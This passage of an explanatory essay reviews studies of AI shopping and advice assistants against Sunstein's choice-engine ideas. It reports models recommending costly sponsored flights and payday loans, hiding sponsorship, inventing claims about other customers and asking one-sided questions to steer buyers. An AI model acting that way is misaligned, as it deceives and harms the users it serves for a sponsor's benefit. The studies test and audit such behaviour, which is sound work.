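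When the explanations left out sustainability, 51 percent of people chose one of the greener options. Plainly stating the environmental advantage did not change this share significantly (54 percent). Describing the benefits of that advantage, for example that recyclable packaging gives materials a second life, raised the share to 69 percent. Saying that other customers had chosen the product for its environmental advantage raised it to 67 percent. People found the choice easier with either of these last two explanations and were just as satisfied with what they chose.

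The claims about other customers are a problem because an explanation that invents popular support is deceptive, even when it serves a good cause. The researchers prompted the model for a concrete observation about what similar customers had done, but gave it only the user's preferences and the product's attributes. The products also had invented brand names. The researchers found that 99.2 percent of the environmental claims matched the verified attribute, but this check did not establish that any customers had behaved as described.

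The choices were hypothetical and the screen showed no prices, so people gave up nothing by choosing the greener option. Driver B in the earlier example would have lost money by doing so. The experiment shows that wording can lead people who are nearly indifferent between two options to choose the one that benefits others, but not that it would persuade anyone to pay for that benefit.

### Advice on saving and investing

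Retirement saving, Sunstein's main illustration, has higher stakes than books or coffee. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divided a fixed balance among several assets, with recommendations from general-purpose language models. They followed the advice to a substantial degree, but it mostly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their risk-adjusted returns. A change in risk does not show that the advice was good, because more risk can suit someone who has been too cautious but not someone about to retire.

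*AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulates what would happen over a lifetime to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice on spending and investing. A representative sample of people wrote the prompts asking for this advice. The model advised men to hold more of their money in shares than it advised women to hold. The researchers randomly changed the gender label on otherwise identical prompts and found that the label itself accounted for about a third of this gap. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

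Like the Medicare trial and the shopping experiments, these two studies did not observe whether people ended up better off. The closest measures of this were expected drug costs and risk-adjusted returns, but each captures only part of what a person might want from a plan or a pension.

### Help and steering use the same methods

In several of these experiments, facts alone had little effect on choices. Medicare patients who saw only costs and ratings switched plans about as often as the control group, neutral descriptions led people to choose the sponsored books only slightly more often, and plain environmental information left choices almost unchanged. Information about fuel costs had similarly little effect on Allcott and Knittel's car buyers. Choices changed more when the software also told people what to make of the facts. A designer will probably have to do this whether the aim is to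 correct present bias or to sell a high-fee fund. Bundorf and colleagues saw this in their own results and warned of "preference manipulation by strategic algorithms".

The Medicare tool let users check its advice by showing the cost and star rating behind each score next to it. A person who cared more about quality could see what the recommended plan lacked and choose another. The book buyers relied mainly on the chatbot's descriptions, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

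Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which kind of tool they have. The Medicare patients were happier with the process when they had recommendations. The book buyers were happier with a chatbot than with the search page, even when the chatbot was set up to serve the sponsor.

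## Tests of AI models, products in use and the rules for them

People can be happy with a tool that is steering them, so researchers also test the AI models directly, without human choosers. They give a model the same shopping task many times while changing a product's price, rating, position or description, and record what it picks. These tests bear on Sunstein's warning about self-interested designers, and on a second warning, in *Brave New World?*, that choice engines might show behavioral biases of their own, perhaps including new ones that nobody can anticipate.

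### Biases of the models' own

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in a simulated online store. In each trial a model looked at two similar products and put one in the cart. They used 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", which they attached to the first product, the second or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials and, for comparison, had 30 people choose between the same pairs.

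For 14 of the 17 models, a higher customer rating added 34 to 81 percentage points to a product's chance of being chosen, compared with 5 points for people. The added messages moved people's choices by 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37. The most effective message was that Wirecutter, a review site, had named the product its top pick.

Because the models had no information about what the user wanted, choosing the better-rated or cheaper product was a sensible default. The effect of position is harder to defend. Viewing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing it by 89 percentage points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35.

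A small advantage in price or rating was often enough to decide the choice, and a larger one added little. When the researchers described the user as being on a tight budget, price became the main factor and ratings lost most of their influence. A choice engine for cars would need to account for the size of a difference, because whether Driver A should buy the efficient car depends on how large the fuel savings are compared with the extra $2,000.

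Sunstein writes that AI need not have present bias, but adds in a footnote that it might. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite earlier findings that language models discount the future more heavily than people do. Those findings come from older models, and heavy discounting is not always a mistake. But a company that wants to correct buyers' neglect of fuel costs should check that its model doesn't also neglect them.

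Brand names can sway models too. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same price, ratings and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A familiar name is a fair way to break a tie, and the preference was weak. An invented brand with even a small advantage, such as a slightly higher rating, won 64 to 80 percent of the time, although Claude was much more likely than the other two to stay with the real brand.

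Designers should worry more about how easily sellers' claims swayed the models. Chu and Hou kept the products identical and added made-up clinical evidence to an invented brand's description. The models then chose that brand 73 percent of the time, as if its rating had risen by 0.17 stars. Claims of scarcity worked only 12 percent of the time. A seller could exploit this weakness without help from the company that runs the choice engine. The advantage would mostly vanish if every seller did it. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the models went back to choosing the real brand in 94 percent of trials.

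A bias in one model can also reach many people at once. Reusens and colleagues point to early evidence that AI shoppers concentrate demand on a few products and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially.

### Models with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as an assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, named sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to favor them without requiring it. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

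Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to the results:

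P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, β is its weight on the user's extra cost as a share of their wealth, and γ is its weight on the company's commission. Most models leaned toward the sponsored flight and responded to the user's wealth, but responded less consistently to the commission.

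Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81 to 94 percent of its replies, depending on the setting. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably, failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors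 would have passed all of these replies.

The worst results involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the loans at least 60 percent of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did.

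Maier and colleagues also tested a way for users to avoid sponsored recommendations. They ran the flight test on twelve models, including two that Wu and colleagues had tested, and added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent on average in the ten open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero in the two OpenAI models.

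The title of their paper overstates the table's effect. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, cut the rate to 2 percent in the open-weight models and 7 percent in the OpenAI models. The request also works only for people who know to make it and care mainly about price. Maier and colleagues do not expect it to protect people from harmful products, because someone in financial distress is not comparing offers. They didn't test it on the payday-loan case, where the open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

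The exact percentages in this kind of research are somewhat uncertain because another AI model usually reads the replies and decides what each one recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge.

The problem also affects newer models. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated shop, reports that sponsored placement cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's purchases that were the best possible from 100 to 63 percent. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 trials.

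### Biased questions

A company could leave the ranking alone and influence the choice earlier, through the questions its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a small artificial test of this.

Headphones A score 9 out of 10 on one feature, say sound, and 4 on comfort. Headphones B score 4 on sound and 10 on comfort. Both score 6 on battery life and cost about the same. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One buyer cares most about comfort and another about sound, but both care more about comfort than battery life, so both truthfully answer "comfort". A recommender that uses only this answer will recommend B to both. For the buyer who cares most about sound, B is worth 0.53 on Li's scale, compared with 0.76 for A.

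Li ran 40 cases in which the recommender was not told which product had a sponsor. When the assistant that questioned the buyers was told only that the company would benefit from one product, its questions changed none of the recommendations. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not the rival's, the share of recommendations going to the sponsored product rose from 40 to 70 percent. Twelve of the simulated buyers ended up worse off and none better off. An AI judge rated every recommendation in 20 of these conversations as consistent with what the buyer had said. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would have reached the same conclusion.

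The test shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not that any company does it. Li invented the buyers' preferences and instructed the assistant to ask one-sided questions. Asking about sound and comfort together would have solved the problem in the headphones example.

Tests on models also leave out the buyer's response. Someone who sees an expensive flight recommended may check another site. In most of these tests, the researchers measured harm only by price or by preferences they had made up. They also wrote the sponsors' instructions themselves, so the results don't show how often companies give such instructions. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed that real people do follow a persuasive chatbot, at least when choosing books. Tests are closer to real purchases when an AI agent does the buying, because the model then decides what is bought.

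### What companies have deployed

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects companies' public statements about their AI assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial feature | What advertisers can do, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below the answer for eligible users of the Free and Go plans | Buy ad space, but not influence answers |
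| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation | Buy ad space outside the answer |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary | Bid through Google's existing ad system |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode | Reach users elsewhere on Meta's platforms with ads informed by their AI chats; Meta discloses no paid placement in the chats |
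| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the app | Cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads | Cannot influence answers or place products in them |

Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported that OpenAI announced its plan to test ads in ChatGPT on January 16, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. The US test started on February 9. OpenAI (2026) then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and promised that ChatGPT's answers would stay "independent and unbiased". CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, warns that advertisers have become a second set of customers, with more money than users.

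A labeled ad below an answer is a much milder influence than anything Wu and colleagues tested. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, cite an independent audit which found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the text of its answers. That finding doesn't show whether commercial interests affect the answers. Users have no way to check whether a company has adjusted its model to favor a product, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *OpenAI's New Business Model*.

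Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends a product when a company intervenes, minus the probability that it would do so without the intervention. This is difficult for outsiders to measure because they see only the system the company has released and cannot observe the second probability.

Advertising can also enter an answer through the outside tools an assistant uses. Many assistants connect to shops, search services and databases through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 public MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57 percent). Most of the ads whose source they could identify came from the services' own operators, often as links that earn a commission.

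Such ads are rare, but the services that carry them disclose little. Only 9 percent of the ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65 percent of the links hid where they led. Any label reaches the assistant as text, and the assistant may leave it out of its answer. So an assistant could keep its own ads separate and still pass on somebody else's. The researchers could not confirm that anyone had paid for each item, and they did not trace the ads to the answers users saw.

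### Why personalization hurts some buyers most

Oren Bar-Gill and Sunstein's book *Algorithmic Harm* (2025) is about sellers who use data to exploit buyers' mistakes. Suppose a subscription is worth $40 a year to each of ten people, but two of them overestimate how much they will use it and would pay $100. A seller who has to set one price will choose $40, because it brings in $400 from all ten, while $100 brings in only $200 from the two. The eight careful buyers thus protect the other two from overpaying. If an algorithm can identify those two, the seller can charge them $100 each, which is $60 more than the subscription is worth to them, while everyone else still pays $40.

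The same data would let a benevolent choice engine warn those two people that they are unlikely to use the subscription. Bar-Gill and Sunstein acknowledge this benefit of personalization, and it makes a complete ban hard to defend. The flight tests show that models already treat users differently according to how rich they seem, but not whether models would single out people who are making a mistake, which is what Bar-Gill and Sunstein fear.

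### Which safeguard fits which failure

Sunstein suggests legal safeguards that include updating consumer protection law, limiting hidden fees and clearly inferior options, possibly imposing fiduciary duties, and recognizing a right not to be manipulated. Each would cover only some of the failures in these tests.

Hidden fees are the easiest target for regulators, who can compare the advertised price with the final one. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires sellers to include unavoidable charges in advertised prices and lets the competition regulator fine offenders up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 fee rule, as issued, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Such rules don't address a sponsored flight whose high price is clearly shown.

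Existing law covers undisclosed sponsorship in many cases. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and tell users who is behind each ad and why they are seeing it. These rules would apply most directly to the replies that left out the sponsorship. Disclosure may not change many choices, though, since "Sponsored" labels had little effect on Salvi and colleagues' book buyers. For ads that arrive through outside tools, Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag on each paid item, which the app could show to the user regardless of what the model writes.

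A limit on clearly inferior options would deal with the expensive flight if its schedule and service were no better than the cheap one's. It would also protect workers from a retirement fund that charges more than an otherwise identical one. It wouldn't help the buyer who wanted good sound, because headphones B are the best choice for someone else.

A fiduciary duty would require the company to act in the user's interest, as a trustee must, so it could cover the questions an assistant asks as well as its final recommendation. US employers who run retirement plans already owe their workers such a duty. But a company could not meet it just by instructing its model to be loyal. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time, down from 45 percent. In Wu and colleagues' version of this test, GPT-5.1 often recommended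 the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time despite a similar instruction. A regulator would therefore need to test what the model does. A strict duty could also be hard to reconcile with earning commissions at all.

The right not to be manipulated is the broadest of these ideas and the hardest to enforce. The closest existing rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Pushing payday loans on someone in financial trouble might qualify, but persuading someone to buy a different novel almost certainly would not. Sunstein's definition would cover more cases, but courts would have to settle the borderline ones.

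Most of these remedies are designed for cases where someone is trying to profit at the user's expense. A model that favors whichever product is listed first harms users even if no one intends it, and neither a disclosure rule nor a ban on manipulation would address that. Updated consumer protection law could require companies to test for such biases before they release a choice engine. The simplest test is to swap the order of two products and see whether the recommendation changes.
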